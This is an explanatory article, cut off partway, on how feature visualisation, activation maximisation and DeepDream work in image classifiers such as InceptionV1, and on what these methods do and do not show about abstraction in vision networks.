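# What feature visualisation and activation amplification reveal about abstraction in vision networks

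## Image classifiers, features and three meanings of abstraction

Feature visualisation is a family of methods for picturing what a part of a trained neural network responds to. A researcher chooses the part, starts from an image that may be pure noise, and gradually changes the pixels to make that part respond more strongly. This procedure is called activation maximisation. Activation amplification, the technique behind Google's DeepDream, starts from an existing picture and strengthens whatever a layer of the network already detects in it.

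The resulting images tend to show edges and stripes when the chosen part is near the network's input, and eyes, snouts or buildings when it is deeper. Researchers have taken this as evidence that vision networks compute increasingly abstract features with depth. To judge that claim, we need to know something about how the networks work and which sense of "abstract" is meant, since the word has at least three in this literature.

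### From a photograph to a class score

An image classifier takes in a photograph as a grid of numbers and returns a score for each category on a fixed list. Most of the classic visualisations come from one classifier, InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) presented it after it won that year's ImageNet classification contest. The averaged outputs of seven versions of the network left the right category out of the top five for 6.67% of the test photographs. A single version, given one crop of each photograph, did so for 10.07% of the validation photographs.

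Newer classifiers passed those figures long ago, but InceptionV1 remains the standard network to study because researchers have examined it so closely. Relying on it introduces a selection effect, since Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) chose it for *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* because its units seemed unusually meaningful to people. They did not know why the units seemed that way.

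Suppose the photograph shows a Labrador retriever. It enters the network as 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. A unit in the first layer covers a patch of 7 × 7 pixels, which is 147 of those numbers. It multiplies each by a weight, a number that training has set, then adds up the products and a constant. A function called ReLU (rectified linear unit) turns any negative result into zero:

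$$a = \max\left(0,\ \sum_i w_i x_i + b\right)$$

The result, *a*, is the unit's activation. If the weights are positive on the left of the patch and negative on the right, the activation is high wherever a light area has a dark area to its right, such as the edge between a pale dog and a dark hedge to its right. A unit's receptive field is the patch of the photograph that its activation depends on.

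In the first layer, units that apply the same 147 weights at different positions on a grid form a channel. The layer has 64 channels, each with its own weights, so its output is a block of numbers with two dimensions for position and one for channel. The next layer takes that block as input and repeats the operation. At several points, a step called max-pooling keeps only the largest activation in each 3 × 3 neighbourhood and halves the grid's resolution.

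Nine "Inception modules" follow three ordinary layers. Each module runs filters of 1 × 1, 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 positions side by side, adds a pooling branch, and stacks the results. This is why researchers' names for these layers begin with "mixed". The sizes below come from Szegedy and colleagues, and the receptive field widths are calculated from the filter sizes and grid spacing.

| Layer | Grid of positions | Channels | Width of receptive field |
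|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 112 × 112 | 64 | 7 pixels |
| conv2d1 | 56 × 56 | 64 | 11 pixels |
| conv2d2 | 56 × 56 | 192 | 19 pixels |
| mixed3a | 28 × 28 | 256 | 59 pixels |
| mixed3b | 28 × 28 | 480 | 91 pixels |
| mixed4a | 14 × 14 | 512 | 171 pixels |
| mixed4b | 14 × 14 | 512 | 235 pixels |
| mixed4c | 14 × 14 | 512 | wider than the photograph |
| mixed4d | 14 × 14 | 528 | wider than the photograph |
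| mixed4e | 14 × 14 | 832 | wider than the photograph |
| mixed5a | 7 × 7 | 832 | wider than the photograph |
| mixed5b | 7 × 7 | 1,024 | wider than the photograph |

A unit in conv2d2 therefore cannot respond to a whole dog unless the dog is less than 20 pixels across. Some of the progression from small patterns to large ones occurs because units in later layers see more of the image, and it would occur whatever the network had learned.

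Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues traced a photograph of a Labrador through these layers. The early layers respond mainly to edges. In later layers, the strongly active channels include some that respond to floppy ears, dog snouts and fur. These names leave out detail. The network has several floppy-ear channels, which appear to respond to ears of different lengths and droopiness, in different surroundings.

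At the end the network averages each of the 1,024 channels of mixed5b over its 49 positions, which leaves 1,024 numbers to describe the whole photograph. Call them *a*₁ to *a*₁₀₂₄. The score for a class *k*, its logit, is a weighted sum of these final features plus a constant:

$$z_k = \sum_{i=1}^{1024} w_{k,i}\, a_i + b_k$$

A last function, softmax, turns the 1,000 logits into probabilities that add up to one:

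$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the logit for "Labrador retriever" exceeds the logit for "golden retriever" by 2, the classifier assigns the first class about 7.4 times the probability of the second. The probabilities always add up to one, even when the photograph shows something that isn't on the list of classes.

A logit is a sum, so it can be divided exactly into contributions from each feature, with feature *i* adding *w*ₖ,ᵢ*a*ᵢ to the Labrador's score. This exact division doesn't work for earlier layers because their activations pass through later nonlinear steps. For those layers, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues estimated a channel's contribution by multiplying its activation by the rate at which the output would rise as that activation rose. They acknowledged that no such method was clearly the right one.

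### Training data and newer networks

InceptionV1 was trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). ImageNet's makers organised it using WordNet, a hierarchy of English word meanings, and by August 2014 it held 14.2 million images under 21,841 concepts. The challenge used 1,000 of those concepts and about 1.2 million training photographs, each with one label.

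The organisers chose the 1,000 classes so that none is an ancestor of another in the hierarchy. A list that includes "Labrador retriever" therefore cannot also include "dog". Many of the classes are dog breeds, some as alike as the Siberian husky and the Eskimo dog, which Szegedy and colleagues print side by side to show how fine the distinctions are. So if InceptionV1 contains a feature common to all dogs, it would have formed without a "dog" label, because it helped to separate the breeds from everything else. The large number of breeds probably explains why the network has so many ear and snout channels.

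InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which slides the same small filters across the whole image. Many newer systems are vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches, often 16 × 16 pixels, and turn each patch into a list of numbers. In every layer, an operation called attention updates each list with a weighted mixture of information from the others, using weights computed from the image. Even in the first layer, a patch in one corner can therefore use information from the opposite corner. The geometric argument about receptive fields does not apply to transformers, so any progression from small patterns to large ones has to come from training.

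Vision networks can also be trained without labels. Some, such as OpenAI's CLIP, learn to match photographs with their captions. Others learn from images alone. *Learned Features*, an online textbook chapter on interpretability, mentions networks trained to colour in pictures or predict the order of video frames. How a network learns a feature common to all dogs depends on which kind of training it had, since a caption may well contain the word "dog".

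### Activation space and two uses of the gradient

At any one position, mixed4d produces 528 activations, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a 528-dimensional space. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) calls the set of all possible combinations of activations "activation space". Each unit is an axis of this space, and a combination of units, such as two parts floppy ear to one part snout, is a direction between the axes. A researcher can measure how far a photograph lies along any such direction, just as along an axis. Whether the features worth naming lie on the axes or between them is an empirical question, so "feature" here covers both.

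Training and feature visualisation rely on the same piece of calculus, and it is easy to confuse them. A gradient is a list of derivatives, one for each number that can change, and each derivative gives the effect of a small change in that number on some target. In training, the target is the loss *L*, a measure of how far the network's probabilities are from the correct label. The photograph stays fixed while each weight moves a small step η against its derivative:

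$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

In feature visualisation the weights stay fixed and the pixels *x* move, in the direction that raises a chosen activation:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\, \frac{\partial a}{\partial x}$$

The network learns nothing during this second process. The pattern in the picture comes from the trained weights, the starting image, and any constraints the researcher has placed on the pixels.

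### Invariance, composition and generality

When Szegedy and colleagues designed InceptionV1, they assumed that later layers hold more abstract features. They expected these features to be less concentrated in space, so they concluded that later modules should contain a larger share of wide filters. They wrote that it remained open whether the network succeeded because of its design principles.

*Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) gives three marks of an abstract feature. It stays the same under most local changes to the input, it can often be built from less abstract features, and it covers more varied phenomena. These properties often occur together, but each can occur without the others.

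Invariance means that a unit's response stays the same when irrelevant aspects of the image change. A unit that responds to a dog's head wherever it appears, at any size and in any light, is highly invariant. But a unit can be invariant without combining parts into a whole. For example, a unit that adds up all the red in a photograph gives the same value even if the pixels are shuffled, and few people would call it abstract for that reason.

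Composition means that the network builds a feature from simpler ones, as it might build a head from eyes, ears and a snout in the right arrangement. A composed feature can still be rigid, since a detector could combine many parts yet respond only to one particular face, at one size and in one place.

Generality is how much a concept covers, so "animal" is more general than "Labrador". A detector that recognised one individual dog from any side and in any weather would be strongly invariant but not general, because it would cover only that dog.

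Each meaning of abstraction needs different evidence. To establish invariance, a researcher varies pose, size or lighting and checks that the activation stays steady. Composition is a claim about weights, so testing it means examining the connections between layers. Testing generality requires a wide sample of the images that activate the feature, including those that activate it weakly. A single image that strongly activates a unit does not establish any of the three by itself. For example, a synthetic image containing an ear, an eye and some fur is consistent with either a composed dog detector or a unit that responds to fur.

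### Buckner's transformational abstraction

The philosopher Cameron Buckner has proposed an account of how a layered network could form abstract categories from particular examples alone. His paper *Empiricism without Magic* (2018) begins with an old problem about triangles. John Locke held that the general idea of a triangle is neither equilateral nor scalene, but "all and none of these at once". George Berkeley ridiculed this. He and David Hume held that people reason with particular triangles that stand in for the rest, but Hume could attribute the choice of suitable examples only to "a kind of magical faculty in the soul". This leaves unexplained how examples with incompatible properties can yield one category, and how a category can yield suitable examples.

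Buckner's solution is geometrical. Computer-vision researchers call size, position and rotation nuisance variables because they change the pixels a great deal without changing the category. A cat seen from the front may be closer in pixel space to a dog seen from the front than to the same cat seen from behind. The regions that belong to the two categories are tangled together like sheets of paper crumpled into one ball, a comparison Buckner takes from the neuroscientists James DiCarlo, Davide Zoccolan and Nicole Rust. A network with many layers can gradually transform this space to flatten the sheets. On this view, Locke's general triangle is a region of the transformed space, so it does not have to look like any triangle.

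The mechanism alternates between convolution and max-pooling. Convolutional filters detect a feature in its various presentations, such as an edge at several neighbouring positions. Max-pooling passes on only the largest of those activations, so the next layer receives the edge's approximate position but not its exact one. That layer combines edges into angles, the next pooling step makes small shifts in the angles' positions matter less, and higher layers repeat the process. Buckner defines abstraction as a matter of degree. One format is more abstract than another, relative to a set of classification tasks, if it tolerates more of the variation that those tasks require it to overcome.

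By this definition, abstraction is mainly invariance, and generality results from it. Buckner sets composition aside in a footnote because the shallow networks of the 1980s and 1990s could perform it just as well, so it cannot explain why deep networks do better. Which details can be ignored also depends on the task. The exact position of an ear is irrelevant for sorting dogs from cats, but it may distinguish one breed from another. InceptionV1 had to keep such details to classify ImageNet images.

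Buckner addresses the puzzle of getting from category to example by arguing that a network's transformations can run backwards. He cites findings that information about pose and position is most accessible in the deepest layers, as well as networks that generate new chairs in a range of orientations. A feature can therefore be insensitive to pose even though the layer around it retains that information.

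Buckner's evidence comes largely from performance. Convolutional networks had reached 50 to 70% accuracy on chairs, the hardest of the 20 categories in a standard test set. This shows tolerance to variation at the output, but not whether pooling produced it layer by layer. Vision transformers also classify photographs well, mostly without such pooling, so pooling is at best one of several mechanisms that work. Buckner discusses adversarial examples, images in which noise that people don't notice changes a network's answer. He replies that his account concerns natural images and coarser detail. That is a fair reply for a theory of the mammalian brain, which is his subject, but it helps less with synthetic images.

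*How are linear representations learned?* (2026) calls a concept abstract when it keeps the same direction in activation space whatever else varies. For example, the step from circle to square should point the same way for red shapes as for blue ones. The paper proves that nonlinear functions weaken this kind of abstraction in idealised networks of infinite width, and reports that removing such functions improved it in DINOv3, a vision model that learns from images without labels. Buckner, by contrast, credits a nonlinear step with producing abstraction. The two claims can both be true, but neither supports the other, because Buckner is concerned with pooling and tolerance while the later paper measures whether a direction stays constant.

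Pictures made by activation maximisation offer a more direct look at what the intermediate layers of a trained network respond to, which neither accuracy figures nor theory can establish. Do these pictures show that a vision network ignores irrelevant variation, builds wholes from parts and forms general categories? Where they fall short, what other evidence can settle the question?

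## How an image is made that excites a chosen unit

Researchers usually set up activation maximisation as a trade-off between the activation of the chosen part of the network and a penalty on images that look unlike photographs:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \big[\, a(x) - \lambda R(x) \,\big]$$

Here *x* is the image, *a*(*x*) is the activation, *R*(*x*) is the penalty, or regulariser, and λ is the weight given to the penalty. When λ is zero, only the activation matters, but when it is very high, the search returns much the same bland image for every unit.

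Nobody can solve this equation directly for a deep network, so a program works towards an answer in small steps:

1. Fill the image with random noise.
2. Run the network on the image and read off the activation.
3. Compute the gradient of the activation minus the penalty with respect to the pixels.
4. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the total.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the total no longer rises or after a set number of steps.

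### The 2009 method and a two-pixel example

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) introduced the method and its name in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. They fixed the image's length (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values) instead of using a penalty. Without such a limit, the activation of a unit that computes a weighted sum could grow without bound as pixel values increased.

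Suppose a unit with weights (4, −3) takes a two-pixel image as input. Pixel values are measured from mid-grey, so negative values are darker, and the image must have length 1. The unit's activation is 4*x*₁ − 3*x*₂. The image that maximises it points in the same direction as the weights, so it is (0.8, −0.6), and the activation is 3.2 + 1.8 = 5. Erhan and colleagues noted that the best image for any first-layer unit is proportional to the unit's weights.

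The loop finds the same answer when it starts from (0.6, 0.8), where the activation is 0. The gradient is (4, −3) everywhere, so a step of 0.1 adds 0.4 to the first pixel and subtracts 0.3 from the second. After each step the program rescales the image to length 1. The activation rises to 2.24, then 3.64, then 4.36, and approaches 5. These figures use the weighted sum before the ReLU function, as the 2009 experiments used the sum before their nonlinear step. After a ReLU, any starting image with a negative sum would have a gradient of zero, so the search could not change it.

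Now add a penalty for differences between neighbouring pixels, *R*(*x*) = (*x*₁ − *x*₂)², and keep the length at 1:

| Weight of the penalty (λ) | Best image | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.80, −0.60) | 5.00 |
| 1 | (0.95, −0.31) | 4.73 |
| 5 | (0.86, 0.52) | 1.87 |
| Pixels forced to be equal | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.71 |

This unit prefers a light pixel beside a dark one. A mild smoothness penalty leaves that contrast visible. At λ = 5 both pixels are light, even though the unit has a negative weight on the second. When the pixels have to be equal, the contrast disappears, and someone who saw only that image would conclude that the unit detects uniform brightness. A smoothness constraint can therefore hide what the unit prefers, and so can other constraints that make these images easier to read.

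Erhan and colleagues tested their method on small networks that had learned, without labels, from handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels and from patches of photographs of 12 × 12 pixels. They ran the search from nine random starting images per unit, and most of the runs ended in roughly the same pattern. Each unit's pattern also tended to activate that unit much more than other units. But with patches of 20 × 20 pixels, the runs no longer ended in the same pattern. They suspected that the earlier runs had agreed because the data were simple. A 12 × 12 patch contains 144 numbers and InceptionV1's input contains 150,528, so for a modern classifier we should expect many different images to excite the same unit.

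### Units, channels, directions and classes as targets

The loop works for any quantity that has a gradient. Write *a*ᵢ,ⱼ,꜀ for the activation of channel *c* at row *i* and column *j*. The usual targets are:

| Target | Quantity to raise |
|---|---|
| One unit | $a_{i,j,c}$ |
| One channel | $\sum_{i,j} a_{i,j,c}$ |
| A direction in activation space | $\sum_c v_c\, a_{i,j,c}$ |
| A class logit | $z_k$ |
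| A class probability | $p_k$ |

DeepDream has a target of its own, the sum of the squared activations of a whole layer.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used the channel target for most of the images in *Feature Visualization*. Each appearance of the channel's pattern raises this target, so the search tends to fill the image with copies. The repetition in many published images comes from this choice of target and shouldn't count as evidence that the channel is tuned to repetition.

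A direction target can combine several channels. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert added a channel for black-and-white images to a channel for mosaics, they got a black-and-white mosaic. But in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016), Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that when they simply added two class units, one often dominated. For example, if "bell pepper" is easier to activate than "candle", the search produces a bell pepper and no candle. They got mixtures by penalising the gap between the two activations.

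Maximising a class's logit usually produces better pictures of that class than maximising its probability. The common explanation is that a probability depends only on the differences between logits. In a network with 1,000 classes, raising the Labrador logit by 1 has the same effect on the Labrador probability as lowering the other 999 logits by 1. Optimisation can therefore raise the probability by removing evidence for other classes, without adding anything that looks like a Labrador.

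Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert suggested another explanation: the softmax function makes the search harder. If all 1,000 logits are equal, each probability is 0.001, and a small rise in one logit raises its probability by only about a thousandth as much. Maximising the logarithm of the probability removes that problem, because the logarithm's derivative with respect to the logit is 0.999 at the same point. In their experience, this gave no better results than maximising the probability itself, which counts against the explanation, though they gave no measurements to support that impression.

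The probability target may still help tell similar classes apart. The logit images that Nguyen and colleagues made for Indian and African elephants were almost indistinguishable. When they switched to probabilities, they got images with distinctive patterns, which they could not yet interpret.

### Why an unconstrained search produces noise

If the image is unconstrained, a search on a deep classifier usually produces one that the network responds to strongly but that looks to a person much like television static.

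One reason is that many tiny changes add up. Suppose we change each of the 147 inputs to a first-layer unit by 0.01, always in the direction that increases the unit's weighted sum. Nobody would notice the changes, but all 147 add to the sum. A unit deep in the network may depend on every number in the image. Adversarial examples exploit the same sensitivity. The bare objective also includes nothing that favours patterns people can see.

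The network's structure adds to the problem. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert pointed to pooling and to filters that move more than one pixel at a time. InceptionV1's first filters are 7 pixels wide and move 2 pixels at a time, so the pixels along any row alternate between being covered by four filter positions and by three. In two dimensions, the gradient can reach one pixel by 16 routes and its neighbours by 12 or 9. This gives the gradient a fine checkerboard pattern whichever unit is chosen. Max-pooling makes the gradient more uneven, because only the position with the highest value in each neighbourhood passes any gradient back. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert said they did not fully understand how the patterns form.

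Newer networks can be worse in this respect. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, used the 2017 method to make ten images for each ImageNet class from a vision transformer. On average, these images had far more energy in fine detail than real photographs. The researchers did not see this excess in older convolutional networks such as VGG. A standard vision transformer has no max-pooling, so pooling cannot be the whole explanation.

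### Penalties on fine detail

Aravindh Mahendran and Andrea Vedaldi studied a closely related problem, called inversion, in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2014). They took the activations that a photograph produced in a layer and searched for an image that would produce the same ones. Many images fit because layers discard information, so the search needs a regulariser to pick out a natural-looking one. In *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015), they applied the same kind of regularised search to activation maximisation.

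One of their regularisers was total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$R(x) = \sum_{i,j} \Big[ (x_{i,j+1} - x_{i,j})^2 + (x_{i+1,j} - x_{i,j})^2 \Big]^{\beta/2}$$

The exponent β controls how the penalty treats sharp edges. If brightness rises from 0 to 1 along a row of pixels, the penalty for a single jump is 1 whatever β is. For ten steps of 0.1, the total penalty is 3.2 if β is 0.5, 1 if β is 1, and 0.1 if β is 2. Values below 1 match photographs better, since photographs contain many sharp edges, but Mahendran and Vedaldi found that such values made artefacts worse. They therefore chose β above 1 and accepted a blurrier image. The two-pixel example uses β = 2.

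Other researchers blurred the image slightly after every step, which also suppresses fine detail. Jason Yosinski and colleagues combined several regularisers in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015). All such methods weaken real edges along with the noise, but a bilateral filter weakens them less because it smooths within regions and leaves strong edges intact. The risk of weakening real edges is greatest for units in early layers, where an edge may be what the unit detects.

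### Random shifts and rotations

A different remedy is to move the image slightly before each step, so that the search raises the average activation over many small transformations τ:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[\, a(\tau(x)) \,\big]$$

This works because fine noise depends on exact alignment. If a checkerboard of single pixels moves by one pixel, every light square lands where a dark one was, and its effect on the unit may reverse. An eye or a patch of fur has much the same effect after such a small shift. At every step, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

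These transformations limit what the images can show about invariance. The search keeps only patterns that excite the unit in several slightly different positions, so it misses anything the unit detects only at one exact position. The resulting image therefore provides little evidence of how tolerant the unit is in general, and none about whether it would still respond to a pattern rotated by 40 degrees.

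### Searching among waves instead of pixels

The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its light and dark bands fall. In photographs most of the energy is in the broad, low-frequency waves.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert searched over the waves. Their program adjusts a set of numbers *z*, multiplies them by fixed scales *w* that favour low frequencies, and converts the result to pixels with the inverse transform:

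$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(w \odot z)$$

With plain gradient ascent, the scale affects each wave twice, once in the gradient and once in the conversion back to pixels. A wave with a tenth of another's scale therefore changes a hundredth as much when the network's gradient at the pixels is equally strong for both. Red, green and blue values are also correlated in photographs, so the search uses colour coordinates that remove that correlation. It runs for 2,560 steps per image.

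Unlike a penalty, a change of coordinates, which optimisation researchers call preconditioning, leaves every image's score unchanged. It only alters which high-scoring image the search reaches first. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert could not tell whether it mainly speeds up the search or also steers it towards smoother results. Their searches were still improving slowly after many steps, which suggests that the main effect is speed. But the images contained less fine noise even with all other constraints switched off, so the change of coordinates may also steer the search.

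MACO, the method of Fel and colleagues, turns this preference into a hard limit. It fixes the magnitude of every wave at the average for ImageNet photographs and lets the search change only the phases:

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(r\, e^{i\varphi}\big), \qquad r = \mathbb{E}\,|\mathcal{F}(\text{photograph})|$$

MACO optimises phase because psychological experiments have found that people recognise objects mainly by phase. It needs no penalty weight λ and uses only two random transformations, added noise and cropping. It also records which pixels the gradient acted on most during the search and makes the rest transparent.

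The two-pixel unit illustrates the effect of fixing the magnitudes. A two-pixel image has only two "waves", the sum of the pixels and their difference, and the phase of each is just a choice of sign. If nine tenths of the energy must go into the sum, as it might in a smooth photograph, the best image is (0.89, 0.45), with an activation of 2.24. The first pixel is still lighter than the second, as it should be, but the second is no longer dark.

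Fel and colleagues compared methods on 500 class images for each of three networks. They measured how far the images were from real photographs of the class, and how often six other classifiers recognised the class. MACO did better on every measure. For images made from the convolutional network ResNetV2, for example, another classifier, DenseNet, recognised 93% of those from MACO and 25% of those from the 2017 Fourier method. Images that resemble photographs score well on these measures, but an image can resemble a photograph without showing what the network uses.

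They also removed parts of MACO one at a time. Without the random crops and noise, the average logit rose from about 5 to 11.7, but the images moved further from real photographs. This is the same trade-off as in the two-pixel example, now in a large network. They acknowledged that an image may need frequencies outside the natural range to reveal that a network relies on something odd.

A good constraint can't make up for a poorly chosen target. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) used MACO to maximise the six units that contributed most to a prediction, and scored how well the resulting images preserved the features behind that prediction. For a vision transformer, the top-1 score was 0.11 with units and 0.99 with features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active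 features from a large dictionary. For ResNet-50, a convolutional network, units scored higher, at 0.92 against 0.83. A confusing picture of a transformer unit may therefore mean that a single unit was the wrong thing to visualise.

### Learned image generators

Smoothness and frequency are crude descriptions of what photographs look like. Nguyen and colleagues used a second neural network, a generator *G*, that had learned to produce realistic images from a list of numbers called a code. Their search changes the code *y* and leaves the pixels to the generator:

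$$y^* = \arg\max_y \; \big[\, a(G(y)) - \lambda \lVert y \rVert \,\big]$$

The gradient passes back through the classifier, then through the generator, to the code. The generator learned to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from the activations of one late layer of CaffeNet, an eight-layer classifier. Codes from earlier layers produced repeated fragments, but codes from this late layer produced whole objects, probably because each number in them carries information about the entire image.

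The resulting images were far more realistic than earlier ones, but the realism could have come from the generator rather than the classifier. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues trained three new classifiers, each on 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and 1,000 altered copies of them. For the first classifier, they cut the copied photographs into quarters and rearranged them. For the second they swapped the colour channels, and for the third they blurred the photographs. They used the same generator throughout. Images for the ordinary classes looked normal, while images for the altered classes showed cut-up objects, wrong colours or washed-out detail.

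This is good evidence that the generator does not simply produce a normal object regardless of what the classifier has learned. But it covers only class units and large alterations, and leaves finer questions open. For example, Nguyen and colleagues argued that if a synthetic image for "lawn mower" contains grass, we can be more confident that the unit responds to grass. But the generator learned from photographs in which mowers usually stand on grass, so it may add the grass itself. Testing the network on mowers without grass would be more decisive.

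The generator also worked best on CaffeNet, the network it came from. Its images were worse for GoogLeNet and worse again for ResNet, and faces came out badly even for CaffeNet. The search settings were chosen to give the best-looking images. No correlation was found between a unit's activation and how recognisable its image was, so a clear image does not indicate a strong response.

### Matching the activations of real photographs

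*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) replaces maximisation with a search that changes an image until the activations in each channel have the same distribution as they do for a set of reference photographs. For a class, the references are random photographs of that class, and for a unit inside the network they are the image crops that activate it most. Matching the distributions discourages repetition, because an image with forty snouts would have many more high snout activations than a photograph of a dog.

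The method compares two distributions by sorting their values. Suppose a channel has activations (0.2, 0.9, 0.5) at three positions in the synthetic image and (1, 0, 2) in a reference photograph. Each synthetic value's target is the reference value of the same rank, so the targets are (0, 2, 1). The loss is the mean squared difference, (0.04 + 1.21 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.5. The search then follows the gradient to reduce this loss.

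Matching alone would also copy irrelevant background. If most photographs of a bird's beak contain grass, the grass channels will be active too. Görgün and colleagues therefore multiply each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the target unit, so a grass channel counts for little if it barely affects the beak unit.

They then checked whether the class images were recognisable, both to the network that they came from and to CLIP, which had no part in making them. The figures are the share of images that each model put in the correct class:

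| Images | ResNet-50, itself | ResNet-50, CLIP | ViT-L-16, itself | ViT-L-16, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 Fourier method | 21.3% | 6.7% | 25.3% | 1.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 44.3% | 3.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 99.8% | 68.2% |
| Real photographs | – | 69.1% | – | 64.8% |

MACO reached only 29.4%, even though it had maximised the logit for the correct class. Maximising a logit, unlike maximising a probability, does nothing to hold the other logits down, and Görgün and colleagues concluded that irrelevant features in the images had raised them.

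VITAL's large lead needs careful interpretation, because its images copy statistics from real photographs of the class and we would therefore expect CLIP to recognise them. They show what is typical of the photographs that excite a unit, weighted by what the unit uses. Activation maximisation instead searches for whatever would excite the unit most, which may be something no photograph contains. Görgün and colleagues also report that every method they tried, including their own, has trouble with complex spatial arrangements. This is unsurprising for VITAL, because sorting discards the positions of the activations. An image with an ear, an eye and a snout in the wrong places could match almost as well as a proper head, so VITAL's images are weak evidence about how a network combines parts into wholes.

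### Several images for one unit

A single image can mislead even when it is accurate, because a unit may respond to more than one thing. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert dealt with this by optimising several images together and adding a term that rewards differences between them. For each image they compute a table *G*, known as a Gram matrix, that records how strongly each pair of channels is active in the same places:

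$$G_{c,d} = \sum_{i,j} a_{i,j,c}\; a_{i,j,d}$$

The diversity term is the negative of the similarity between these tables, added up over all pairs of images *m* and *n*:

$$C = -\sum_{m} \sum_{n \neq m} \frac{G^{(m)} \cdot G^{(n)}}{\lVert G^{(m)} \rVert \, \lVert G^{(n)} \rVert}$$

Summing over positions removes information about where things are, so moving a dog's head to another corner barely changes the table. The search has to find different content to improve its score.

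Generating a diverse set of images corrected at least one plausible mistake. The ordinary image for unit 143 in mixed4a looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes and a downward curve. The diverse set included images with no eyes and one with an upward curve, which suggested that the unit mainly responds to fur. Photographs that activated the unit supported this, including one of a spoon with a fur-like colour and texture. But pushing the images to differ can introduce unrelated details, such as stray eyes, so a diverse set is best treated as guesses to check against photographs.

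In May 2026, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, went further and made the target a whole distribution of images. They begin with the distribution *p* of natural images. Among all the distributions whose average activation reaches a chosen level, they take the one closest to *p*, measuring closeness by a standard quantity called KL divergence. The answer has a simple form, in which *s*(*x*) is the activation and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one:

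$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z}$$

Suppose 90% of natural images give a feature an activation of 0, 9% give it 1, and 1% give it 3. With β = 1, these shares become about 67%, 18% and 15%. Images that excite the feature strongly become much more common, but those that excite it weakly still appear. As β grows, the distribution concentrates on the images with the highest activation.

Zhou and colleagues use this framework to criticise the older methods. They show that maximising *a*(*x*) − λ*R*(*x*) is equivalent to picking the most probable image from a distribution in which the regulariser represents what is known about real photographs. The most probable outcome can be very untypical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but a typical sequence has about 600 heads. Similarly, the optimised image may be so extreme that it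 resembles none of the images the feature normally responds to.

To draw samples from *q*, they use a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image by removing the noise in many small steps. At each step they also push the image in the direction that raises the activation. They tested this on 100 features of DINOv3, taken from a relative of the sparse autoencoder, and tuned each method to reach a similar activation, on average 16.2 for their samples and 16.5 for MACO. Their samples scored 0.58 on QualiCLIP, an automatic measure of image quality, and MACO's images scored 0.42.

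Because the activations were nearly equal, the comparison shows that these features can respond strongly to images with fewer visible artefacts than MACO's, but not that the samples describe the features more accurately. The automatic scores measure how an image looks, which favours a generator that learned from photographs. Zhou and colleagues concede that their method may miss evidence that matters to the network but does not look natural. The samples could therefore miss a preference that photographs rarely satisfy, like the strong contrast in the two-pixel example. The method is also slower and needs more memory than direct optimisation.

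## DeepDream and the choice of layer to amplify

A DeepDream user picks a layer and a starting picture but doesn't specify a pattern for the program to look for. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) introduced the technique in a Google post, *Inceptionism*, where they summed up the instruction as "Whatever you see there, I want more of it!" They released the code two weeks later with a second post, *DeepDream* (2015).

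### How the program amplifies a layer

The code is a notebook called *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*. It uses InceptionV1 trained on ImageNet and amplifies the layer mixed4c unless the user names another. Its example is a photograph of a cloudy sky, 1,024 pixels wide, and the program treats it as follows:

1. Make three smaller copies of the picture, each 1.4 times smaller than the last. The smallest is about 373 pixels wide.
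2. Take the smallest copy, shift it at random by up to 32 pixels to discourage fine noise, and run the network as far as the chosen layer.
3. Compute how the sum of the layer's squared activations depends on each pixel, move the pixels a step in the direction that raises it, and undo the shift.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times.
5. Subtract the unaltered copy, which leaves only the detail that the program has added. Enlarge this detail, add it to the next larger copy, and return to step 2.

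The different sizes matter because a layer's receptive field has a fixed width in pixels. An eye 50 pixels across takes up 13% of the smallest copy's width but only 5% of the full picture's. The program therefore lays down large patterns first and fills them with smaller ones. TensorFlow's later tutorial, *DeepDream*, shows that working at only one size produces a noisy, low-resolution picture in which all the patterns are about equally large.

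The squares in step 3 produce the amplification. Write *a*ₖ for the activation of unit *k* in the chosen layer, and take half the sum of the squares so that the derivative is tidy:

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k a_k^2, \qquad \frac{\partial E}{\partial a_k} = a_k$$

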